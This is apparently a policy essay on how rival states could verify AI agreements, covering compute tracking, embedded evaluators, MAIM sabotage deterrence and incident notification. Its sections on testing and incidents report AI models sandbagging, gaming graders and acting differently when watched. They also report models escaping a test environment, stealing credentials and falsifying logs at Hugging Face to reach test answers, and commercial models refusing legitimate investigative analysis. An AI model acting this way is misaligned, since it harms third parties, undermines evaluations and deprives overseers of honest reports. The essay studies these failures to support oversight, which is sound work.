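Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification for large-scale computing: security features inside chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, sensors that measure physical quantities such as power, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They regard satellite images as a supplement. The table regroups these methods and adds several others.

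| Method | What it can prove | Secrets it exposes | How a state could evade it | Available now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | A large data centre exists | Few | Smaller or disguised sites | Yes |
| Electricity records | A site draws heavy, steady power | A region's industrial activity | Private generators, or sites beside factories | Only if the rival's utilities cooperate |
| Chip register | Who holds each new chip, and where | The size and location of a country's stock | Smuggling, and chips older than the register | Not between rivals |
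| Devices in or beside chips | What work the chips did | Models and data, if the device leaks | Tampering, or chips without the device | In part, but not secure against a state |
| Rerunning samples of work | The declared work took place as described | Code and training data, unless shielded | Doing other work elsewhere | In research only |
| Resident evaluators | How a developer trains, tests and monitors | Almost everything | Withholding documents or limiting interviews | At two American companies |
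| Whistleblowers and interviews | That a violation took place | Whatever staff know | Using few, loyal or frightened people | Yes |

A chip register could work because so few companies make the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, that TSMC produces almost all of them, and that only three firms make the fast memory the chips need. A register could follow every new chip from factory to data centre. However, none of these five companies is Chinese, so Beijing would have to trust a register that relied largely on companies in the United States and its partner countries.

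Existing chips are harder to locate. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings for only 15%. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. That would be enough for 34 runs like the one above, though the missing chips probably have many owners. They also think that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips could escape detection if a state tried to conceal it. A good register would confine this problem to the start of an agreement, because new chips could no longer reach hidden sites.

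Electricity records can narrow the search for an AI data centre but rarely confirm that a site is one, because the world has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, and smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw heavy power day and night.

### Checking what declared chips did

Inside a declared data centre, inspectors can compare the reported work with the amount the chips could have done. At full speed, 29,000 chips could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. If the inspectors know only that the chips ran at between 35% and 45% of that speed, the total could be anywhere from 8.8 × 10²⁵ to 1.13 × 10²⁶. That gap of about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations could hide a quarter of the original run. Baker and colleagues therefore say that researchers still need better estimates of how hard the chips can work and how much power they draw while doing it.

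Inspectors could also rerun part of the training. A developer regularly saves copies of a partly trained model, and it can give inspectors a digital fingerprint of each one, a short code that would change if anyone altered the copy. The inspectors later pick random stretches of the training, repeat them on a computer that both sides trust, and check whether they arrive at the next saved copy. If the developer falsified 1% of the stretches, rerunning 100 would have a 63% chance of exposing this (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and rerunning 300 would have a 95% chance. In a run of 10,000 stretches, rerunning 300 would take 3% of the original computing.

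This assumes that a rerun reliably exposes a false record, but the same calculation can give slightly different results on different machines, and a developer might design data to fool a partial rerun. Rivals also do not yet have a computing cluster that both trust. Baker and colleagues want governments to start by building small clusters.

Chips could keep the records themselves. Many already have versions of the necessary security features, such as secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved software. Other designs would limit what a chip can do, for example by making it stop unless it receives a fresh licence. But a buyer in one country would have to trust hardware from the rival country, which might contain a backdoor. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get round both the built-in features and the external devices until research advances substantially.

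*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would avoid some of this distrust by recording all traffic between the data centre and the outside world, instead of examining each chip. Inspectors could check a developer's claims against this raw evidence. The design does not address computing in undeclared data centres.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) acknowledges that many of the ideal technical methods aren't feasible yet, but argues that physical inspections can often replace them. An inspector in the building can count chips, read meters and watch engineers switch machines off. Inspections are possible today, but an inspector who walks around a rival's best data centre learns more than a well-designed meter would reveal, so governments that want verification soon will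 probably have to expose some of their secrets.

### Whistleblowers

Whistleblower programmes need no new hardware, but they depend on how many people know about a violation. Suppose each person who knows has a 2% chance of reporting it in any year. If 50 people know, the chance that at least one reports it within a year is 64%, compared with 10% if only five know. If AI takes over more of the work, fewer people will need to know, so whistleblower programmes could become less effective as the danger grows.

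Staff also have to believe that reporting is safe. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak. An engineer who reported a secret government project to a rival power would risk prison, so an agreement between states would need an international body that staff could legally report to.

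### Models that underperform and developers who train to the test

Capability tests are better at showing that a model has a capability than that it lacks one. A model that breaks into a well-defended system has shown that it can, but one that fails may lack the skill, have had poor tools, or have deliberately underperformed. This makes verification harder, because a state that wants to show it is below a threshold will offer a low score as evidence.

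A model can underperform on a test without any instruction from its developer. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites the group's earlier work with OpenAI, which showed that models behave differently when they are aware of being tested or watched. The same collaboration found that, as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour what the grader prefers over what users ask for. If a model learns that high hacking scores lead to restrictions, it might do worse on purpose.

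A developer can also produce a low score deliberately. It might train the model to refuse certain tasks unless the user enters a secret phrase, or hand over a weaker model than the one it uses. Choosing which scores to submit also distorts results, even if it looks honest. If a test has a random error of 4 points, a developer that tests 25 equally capable versions and submits only the lowest score will understate their ability by about 8 points on average.

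Companies with products to sell usually want to inflate their models' scores, which they can do by training on questions like those in the test. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that researchers have repeatedly found AI tests easy to game. On a safety test, such training makes a model look less dangerous than it is. The model may learn to refuse the test's requests for help with a weapon but still answer a differently worded request.

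Honest tests also have limits. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it is very difficult to make sure results reveal much beyond the specific settings of the test. Stanford researcher Anka Reuel added that results become less reliable as testers move from single models to systems of several agents, because more things can vary.

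Secret, freshly written tasks make it harder to train a model to the test. Access to the weights helps testers detect underperformance, because they can briefly retrain the model on the skill being tested and see whether a hidden ability appears. In research that Tse and colleagues cite, ten unrelated examples were enough to restore dangerous knowledge, so suppressed abilities may often come back easily. But a government that hands its best model's weights to a rival has given the model away, so the testers would have to work on a machine that they couldn't copy anything from. They would also need fingerprints of the weights to check that the model they tested is the one the developer uses.

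Missiles are easier to inspect than neural networks. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how inspectors under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles used neutron detectors to tell one type of missile from another. Trained experts on either side could check the readings against an objective standard. Researchers are trying to determine a neural network's abilities from its internal structure, but according to the paper, these methods do not yet produce evidence that experts in general would accept.

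### Why research automation is the hardest to confirm

AI research automation leaves no distinctive trace that a satellite could photograph. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by MIRI, a research institute that favours halting frontier development, explains that it is a poor threshold to monitor because a model that gets better at programming also gets better at AI research. A developer can therefore approach full automation without a project aimed at it. Progress is also gradual, and a developer can improve a finished model with better tools after any test. MIRI instead recommends monitoring the production of advanced chips and their concentration in data centres. These are much easier to verify, but they give only loose evidence of what the chips are used for.

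Even outsiders invited in by a developer struggle to verify an indicator. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research and found that its staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks on the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees for its later estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. METR reports that much of the confidential evidence still had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

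They also disagree about what such evidence means for a threshold. Within days of METR's estimate, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 without declaring that it had crossed one of the company's thresholds for autonomous AI. Zvi argues in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that nobody could be confident in that decision given METR's findings. If a company and a well-informed critic in the same country can't agree on how to interpret the evidence, Washington and Beijing are unlikely to agree either.

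*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) identifies three features of AI research that a verifier could use. Researchers need computing power to test ideas, few people can advance the frontier, and AI will probably do more of the work. A government could watch whether a rival's leading researchers suddenly change jobs or stop publishing. These signs will fade as AI replaces those researchers, but the AI systems will run on chips and leave records there. Inspectors may therefore learn more from data-centre logs than from staff surveys, if the rival lets them in.

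### Resident evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. These pledges led to the first large trial of inspection from inside companies, though only between companies and outside groups in the same country.

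Anthropic began with the consulting firm Accenture. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years, and acknowledged that no standards yet existed for evaluators' access or reporting. The choice was open to criticism because, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out, Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluation work and the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that resident evaluators should have no other major business with the companies they assess.

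METR has stronger terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified.

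The independent evaluators at Anthropic can't see customer data, legally privileged communications or, generally, the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds the architecture because it fears leaks from evaluators who may also work with other companies. Anthropic would surely withhold more from a Chinese inspector than from an American nonprofit it invited in.

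METR's November estimate came from an earlier project, which Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said began well before the new programme and was separate from it, ETV Bharat reports. Under its terms, METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence and list the important findings that rested on that evidence. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement, but they know which findings depend on it.

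OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and the announcement by Apollo Research set out some of the terms:

| Assessor | Task at OpenAI | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with OpenAI choosing whom they can interview |
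| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Analysis of models' inner workings during training | Written mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

These are useful studies, but OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Zvi notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the assessors cannot see the company's Slack messages and that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Apollo can publish information from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises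 OpenAI's power to approve team members and choose which staff they speak to. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but METR's published proposal also called for access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI presents the programme as a first phase, so the terms may improve.

Mother Jones reports that the outside team that examined the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site. The team had so much material to read that it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, described the agents' conclusions as often wrong or overconfident. Inspectors of a rival's programme would face the same volume of records with less help from the staff.

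METR has also tested a form of inspection that might suit governments better. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. METR designed the exercise to repeat at regular intervals instead of waiting for a product release, so a company can't avoid it by keeping a model private. But the participants approved which confidential facts METR could publish, and a rival power would be unlikely to give its competitor that right.

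### The 150-kiloton dispute

In July 1974, President Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited underground nuclear tests with a yield above 150 kilotons. American scientists could not visit Soviet test sites, so they estimated each yield from the explosion's seismic waves. The two countries spent years arguing over whether these estimates showed cheating.

The same explosion produces different waves in different places. Beneath the Nevada test site, hot rock in the Earth's mantle absorbs much of the energy. The rock beneath the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, is colder and transmits it better. Seismologists later described the difference with two formulas, in which m is the seismic magnitude and Y the yield in kilotons:

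Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 × log₁₀ Y

Semipalatinsk: m = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀ Y

A 150-kiloton explosion has a magnitude of about 5.7 in Nevada and 6.1 at Semipalatinsk. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to the Soviet explosion would calculate a yield of about 460 kilotons and conclude that Moscow had tested at three times the limit. American analysts knew they had to correct for the difference in rock, but they disagreed about by how much. Overestimating the Semipalatinsk magnitude by 0.1 raises the estimated yield of a 150-kiloton explosion to more than 200 kilotons.

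In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. Many seismologists thought the correction for Kazakhstan's geology was too small. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1988 that the estimated yields were consistent with Soviet compliance. The administration had probably accused the Soviet Union of cheating because the geology made the tests seem larger than they were.

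The original agreement required the two countries to exchange data, after ratification, on the geology of their test sites and the yields of selected explosions, so that each could calibrate its readings. But the United States put off ratification for years, partly because it doubted that it could verify the limit, and this delayed the exchange of data that would have reduced that doubt.

The two governments resolved this circularity with the Joint Verification Experiment. On 17 August 1988 Soviet scientists helped measure an American explosion in Nevada, and on 14 September American scientists helped measure a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk. Both teams buried a cable near the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushed the cable, and they could calculate the yield from how fast the cable shortened, without assuming anything about the mantle. Each side could then compare that figure with its own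 seismic readings.

The experiment helped the two countries agree on new inspection rules in 1990, including a right to take such measurements on site for tests planned above 50 kilotons. The treaty came into force that December, after the Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test in October.

Rivals should calibrate a measure together before they rely on it to accuse each other. American and Chinese institutes could start with an open-weight model that both already have, so neither side would have to reveal a secret one. Each would run the same tests, and the two would then compare scores and trace any difference to its cause, such as better tools, more attempts or a different rule for what counts as cheating. Next, they could let each other's inspectors monitor one modest training run and compare the power readings with the declared number of operations.

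Such a calibration would become outdated much sooner than one for a test site. The rock beneath Semipalatinsk stayed the same from one explosion to the next, and measuring an explosion did not change it. New models need different amounts of computing for the same result and may respond differently when they recognise a test, so the two institutes would have to repeat the calibration for each generation.

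## Using warning signs to justify sabotage

A government can act on its own measurements even if it has never calibrated them with its rival's. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence in which each state threatens to disable any rival AI project that seems about to give its owner dominance. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War stand-off in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack.

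MAIM depends on warning indicators much more than MAD did. A nuclear power could in principle wait for warheads to explode before retaliating. Under MAIM, a government has to attack before its rival has done any harm, so its only justification is a sign that harm is coming.

### The argument for MAIM

The argument has four premises:

1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence could dominate all others, perhaps even by neutralising their nuclear weapons.
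2. A state that lost control of a superintelligence would endanger all others too.
3. Rival states will understand this and watch each other's progress.
4. They can disable a threatening project more easily than its owner can protect it.

If all four hold, a state has a reason not to bid for dominance, because it must expect to be sabotaged before it succeeds. Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement.

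States' threatened responses escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, then to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally wider hostilities. The paper describes physical attacks as probably unnecessary. It also predicts that owners will struggle to protect their projects, since an underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

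### A prediction and a recommendation

*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that states will behave this way by default, without any treaty. It also recommends measures to make the stand-off safer, which could be good advice even if the prediction is wrong.

The paper cites the United States' serious consideration of crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s as evidence that states contemplate preventive attacks. But the United States did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964, so the episode is also an example of a great power tolerating a capability it feared. In April 2025, MIRI asked why no threats or sabotage beyond export controls were yet visible. Their apparent absence is only weak evidence against the prediction, because successful covert sabotage would not be visible either.

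The risk of a preventive attack depends heavily on what leaders believe about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed human abilities. A later version of Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, quoted in the newsletter Import AI, finds that an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that people easily overstate such advantages, because opposing armies adapt and decisive victories between great powers are very hard to achieve even with perfect intelligence.

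The recommendations draw on the Cold War. In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the superpowers limited their defences so that each would stay vulnerable to the other. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly want states to agree not to fortify their AI projects. They also want states to make clear how their responses would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and accept inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. They regard the stand-off as temporary and do not want it to last for decades.

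If governments already intend to sabotage each other's projects, these measures could prevent misunderstandings. If they don't, explicitly threatening sabotage would create a new danger. The advice to limit damage and allow inspections is sound in both cases, but advertising a readiness to attack is sound only if the prediction of sabotage is correct.

### What a government would have to see

Jason Ross Arnold, writing in AI Frontiers, identifies four obstacles to the monitoring that MAIM requires. The most basic is that chips, computing power and data centres are poor proxies for progress, as DeepSeek-R1 showed. Arnold wants governments to track new algorithms, new model designs, more efficient use of data, skilled staff and energy as well. This would help, but most of these are harder to see from outside than a data centre.

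The second obstacle is speed. A breakthrough could be over before intelligence agencies understood it, particularly if superintelligence emerged within the "minutes, hours, or days" that the philosopher Nick Bostrom has described. Knowing this, a government might act on weaker evidence than it would otherwise accept.

Arnold also expects development to be spread over many laboratories and sites, with at least a dozen frontier developers in the United States alone. This seems his least serious objection for now, because few organisations have the chips for the largest training runs. He thinks China can observe American development more easily than the United States can observe Chinese development, since American laboratories have lax security and Chinese ones have close ties to the state, though Chinese developers reveal a good deal by publishing models.

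Finally, the spying itself could cause a crisis. An agent who copies a laboratory's records to judge its progress can also pass on its methods, and the victim can't know which the agent intended. Arnold adds that a state would have reason to spread false information understating its progress to avoid sabotage. Setting a threshold for attack would therefore make the evidence of a rival's progress less reliable.

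### Seven conditions for deterrence

MIRI compares MAIM with seven conditions that it draws from deterrence theory:

| Condition | MIRI's assessment of MAIM |
|---|---|
| The rival can't do the forbidden thing without crossing the red line | Doubtful, because progress is gradual and general |
| The deterring state can monitor the line | Probably not without inspections |
| It can state the line clearly | Not yet |
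| It is able to carry out its threat | It could probably delay a project but not stop it |
| It is willing to carry out its threat | Uncertain, especially for open attacks |
| The threatened cost exceeds the expected gain | Doubtful if the gain is world dominance and the cost is a delay |
| The rival responds to costs and benefits | Unclear, since fear could make it cautious or reckless |

Gradual progress lets a state approach a red line in steps so small that none seems to justify an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing. AI does most of the work on about a quarter of research tasks at Anthropic, which has not reached an intelligence recursion. If that share keeps rising by a few points a month, a Chinese analyst will find it hard to pick the month when Anthropic crosses the red line.

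A red line at full automation also comes late. MIRI points out that the same systems might write ordinary software one week and design a weapon that disables a nuclear arsenal soon afterwards. A state could set the line earlier, at the ability to automate research, but developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state can use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI's most damaging objection is that the state needs those inspections to find out whether its rival has crossed the line, so it can't make a convincing threat until it has them. MIRI says the state could get around this by threatening assets unrelated to dangerous AI, but the rival would have good reason to resist that as blackmail.

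Satellites can find large data centres, so a government could threaten to sabotage any large site whose owner refused an inspection. But that threat would also endanger the computing of thousands of ordinary customers, and the government would presumably have to open its own sites to inspection in return.

### Why a state might race anyway

In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) question whether even a believable threat of sabotage would work. A state loses its project whether it gives it up or suffers sabotage. Since the outcomes are nearly the same, it may as well continue and hope to succeed.

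Suppose, with invented numbers, that superintelligence would be worth 100 to a government and the project costs 5. If sabotage had a 90% chance of stopping the project, continuing would still be worth 0.1 × 100 − 5 = 5 on average, so the government would continue. Sabotage would need a success rate above 95% to deter it. Saboteurs could instead add a punishment. If every successful attack also did 10 units of damage to other assets, the expected value of continuing would fall by 9, to −4.

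MIRI reaches a similar conclusion. It calls a threat to make the project fail "deterrence by denial" and a threat to do wider damage "deterrence by punishment", and considers denial generally more stable. But it doubts that sabotage is effective enough for denial. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. If denial is too weak, the deterring state has to threaten punishment, which brings a much greater risk of war.

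*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies that MAIM can help even if it doesn't stop a rival from pursuing superintelligence. A threat aimed at fully automated research could persuade the rival to use a slower and safer method. In the example above, if a supervised project would be worth 8 and draw no attack, the government would prefer it to the race, which has an expected value of 5. This largely answers Rehman and colleagues, provided the deterring state can tell the two projects apart. But whether people or AI systems direct a rival's research is among the hardest facts to verify.

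A state with peaceful intentions would protect its data centres if another government had announced plans to sabotage them. The reply's further claim, that a rival would reveal belligerent intentions by protecting its project and refusing to negotiate, is therefore unconvincing.

### How far the authors' reply succeeds

Hendrycks and Khoja have the better argument about speed. David Abecassis objected that a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks. They reply that it would take months to years in most projections, and the acceleration in the model by Chan and colleagues also takes many months. But much of that time could pass before a rival was sure of the facts, since METR needed 11 weeks to measure Anthropic's speed-up even with the company's cooperation.

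They also deny that deterrence needs precise red lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested the limit by taking down the American power grid. This shows that a state can deter others while staying vague about how it would respond, but not that it can be vague about what would trigger the response. Everyone would know if the grid had failed, whereas two governments could examine the same laboratory and disagree about whether a recursion had begun.

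Critics had compared MAIM unfavourably with MAD, partly because a victim may not know who sabotaged it. Hendrycks and Khoja reasonably reply that MAIM relies on disrupting a project in advance, not on retaliation, and that a developer can fear sabotage without knowing who would carry it out. But they also say that early sabotage can show a rival that it has crossed a line. Hidden sabotage can't send that warning, because the developer may mistake it for an ordinary fault. A developer that expects sabotage may also mistake an ordinary fault for an attack and blame a country that did nothing.

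The broadest reply from MAIM's defenders is that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. The uncertainty would exist anyway, but a policy of attacking on uncertain intelligence makes each misreading more damaging. The reply therefore only partly answers Rehman and colleagues' warning about premature attacks based on poor intelligence.

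Rehman and colleagues also call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja consider it self-defence against a bid for total power, and expect international norms to shift towards that view. China's press has so far shown little sign of such a shift. *Military strikes on China's data centers*, an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, responded to an American think tank's discussion of such strikes by equating talk of force against civilian infrastructure with terrorism. The editorial suggests that Beijing might see a threat of sabotage as aggression, though an editorial is not government policy.

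### When fear makes each side want to strike first

A government that suspects its rival of nearing a breakthrough can attack or wait. The table gives invented losses for each outcome:

| | Rival is near a breakthrough | Rival is not near one |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 60 | 50 |
| Wait | 100 | 0 |

A needless attack causes a loss of 50 because the rival retaliates. Attacking a rival that is close causes a loss of 60 because the attack may also fail to prevent the breakthrough. If p is the probability that the rival is close, the expected loss is 50 + 10p from attacking and 100p from waiting. Attacking has the lower expected loss only when p is above about 56%.

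Now suppose that the rival might attack first, with probability s, and that this would cost 80. Attacking is then the cheaper choice when:

80s + (1 − s) × 100p > 50 + 10p

If there is a 10% chance that the rival is close to a breakthrough, the government gains by striking first once it puts the chance of being struck above 59%. If there is a 50% chance that the rival is close, the threshold falls to 17%. If the rival is certainly nowhere near a breakthrough, fear of being struck is the only reason left to attack, but the government still gains by attacking once it puts the chance of being struck above 62.5%.

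A single mistaken intelligence report could start this process. Suppose each government puts p at 10% and s at 40%, so neither attacks. The report then raises the first government's p to 50%, and it prepares a strike. The second government learns of the report and knows it is wrong, but also knows how its rival will interpret it. Its estimate of s therefore rises above 59%, and it wants to attack first.

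The fear has this effect only because a state loses more by being attacked first than by attacking first. If being attacked first meant a loss of 50 instead of 80, fear alone would never justify an attack. In practice the difference might be small, since a state whose data centres were damaged could still damage its rival's. It would be larger if the first strike also delayed the victim's response long enough for the attacker to finish its own project.

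This is a reason to doubt the advice against fortifying AI projects. Leaving projects vulnerable makes a bid for dominance riskier, but it also increases the reward for striking first. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making the AI industry more resilient instead, so that an attack would achieve less. Resilience is the better choice if the greater danger is a mistaken attack, and vulnerability is better if the greater danger is a determined bid for dominance that others have correctly identified.

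MAIM could also prolong the period of danger. Sarah Kreps argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that most of the risk comes from the long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, and that faster development could make relations more stable. A stand-off that postpones superintelligence, as Hendrycks and colleagues intend, would give the rivals more time to misread each other, but also more time to agree on inspections. Kreps seems to undervalue that second effect if nobody yet knows how to control superintelligence.

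### Breakwater and other games

Researchers can't test these arguments on real governments, so they use games. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, a game about a U.S.-China AI race in which either side might attack the other's AI industry by military force, cyberattack or other means. Its designers want to know under what conditions competitors resort to such attacks, how beliefs about the pace of AI affect the risks they take, and what makes the competition more or less stable.

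The second question bears most directly on MAIM. If players who expect AGI soon are willing to attack on weaker evidence, a new forecast that AGI is near could raise the risk of attack as much as a new model could. RAND presents its first results as observations and hypotheses from early plays of the game, so researchers can use them to decide what to study, but not to establish how often real leaders would attack.

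MIRI reports that in other exercises, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other in secret. Both teams kept developing AI, but more slowly, and MIRI's author had not seen espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halt development. These results give some support to the prediction that states would turn to sabotage, but very little to the hope that sabotage would prevent superintelligence. The sample is small, and the players did not risk real losses such as the destruction of a city.

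Mathematical models give similarly bleak results. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* starts with a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if they both cooperated. Mutual cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but both states choose sabotage. This outcome follows more from the choice of game than from any fact about AI. The later versions of the model are more informative, because adding powerful new weapons and the option of a pre-emptive strike makes the rivalry even less stable.

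### Attacking or consulting on the same evidence

The same indicator could instead require the two governments to talk. Suppose American analysts see a Chinese company move most of its chips from customer services to research. With a consultation threshold, they would only have to decide whether the move is worth asking about, rather than whether it is the start of a recursion, as an attack threshold would require. The cost rule would also justify a call on far weaker evidence than it would an attack.

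The Chinese company would also have less reason to hide that it was moving the chips if it expected questions rather than sabotage. If it feared sabotage, it would try to conceal the move, perhaps by spreading the work over smaller sites. It might still refuse to answer some questions to protect trade secrets, but the Americans would learn from a refusal where to look next.

Consultation also lets rivals learn from a false alarm. If the chips turn out to be running a drug-discovery project, analysts can take that into account next time. After an attack, nobody can establish what the project would have become. The attacker can believe that it prevented a catastrophe, so it never finds out how unreliable its indicator is.

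Hendrycks and Khoja recommend continuing dialogue and see deterrence as an "organic" route to cooperation because, they argue, wary states will accept inspections only under pressure. RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, arguing that both countries want to avoid an unwanted war but that cooperation won't come about organically and needs deliberate diplomacy. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, likewise favours mutual restraint, assurances and resilience over threats of preventive war. Some pressure may be needed to bring a reluctant government to the table, but publicly threatening its data centres seems a poor way to persuade it to open them to inspection.

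A serious weakness of consultation is that a government bidding for dominance would gladly talk while its project continued. If time horizons double every four months, they would grow by about 19% during a month of talks and nearly triple in six months. The two sides could limit the delay by agreeing beforehand how soon each must answer, which records it must show, and what work it must suspend if it can't explain the indicator reading in time.

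## Telling a rival about an AI incident

A government that asks about a rival's research can usually wait a few days for an answer. An explanation is much more urgent once an AI agent is inside another country's computers, because the victim will soon form its own theory about who sent it. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of a company and of an Australian government agency. The company waited more than a week to learn who was responsible, and Australia waited almost twelve weeks.

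### What counts as an AI incident

An AI incident is a discrete event that causes or threatens serious harm. A slow trend, such as the growing share of Anthropic's research that AI does, is not an incident, because there is no moment at which one government should call another about it. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* (Elmgren and Koh) also excludes gradual problems, which need sustained work rather than an emergency response.

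In a near miss, luck or a safeguard prevents the harm. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping from their test environments. A near miss that threatened serious harm fits the definition of an incident, but it doesn't require an urgent call once the danger has passed. Experts could discuss near misses in routine exchanges so that developers elsewhere could learn from them.

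A duty to notify a rival of AI incidents is useful only for events that the notifying government did not want, including crimes by private groups on its territory. A deliberate AI attack by a state may also cause serious harm, but the attacker usually wants to keep it secret.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its network over a weekend. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the AI stole credentials, moved between internal systems and left more than 17,000 recorded events. The company reported the break-in to law enforcement. It did not know which model had carried out the attack, but suggested it was either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight model without restrictions.

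On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack during an internal test of hacking skills, so neither suggestion was right. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype, and OpenAI had reduced their safeguards for the test. The models escaped from the test network and searched Hugging Face's servers for the test answers.

To Hugging Face, the victim, this looked hostile. The models used stolen credentials and took over an account on another service to relay their traffic. According to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, Reuters reported that they also tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. A spy or a criminal might have done the same. The evidence that the models were only trying to pass a test was in OpenAI's records, which Hugging Face could not see.

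Commercial AI models also refused to process the attack data for Hugging Face's analysts, because the models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. A government that may have to explain an intrusion quickly would need a suitable model ready beforehand.

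### The Medicare portal

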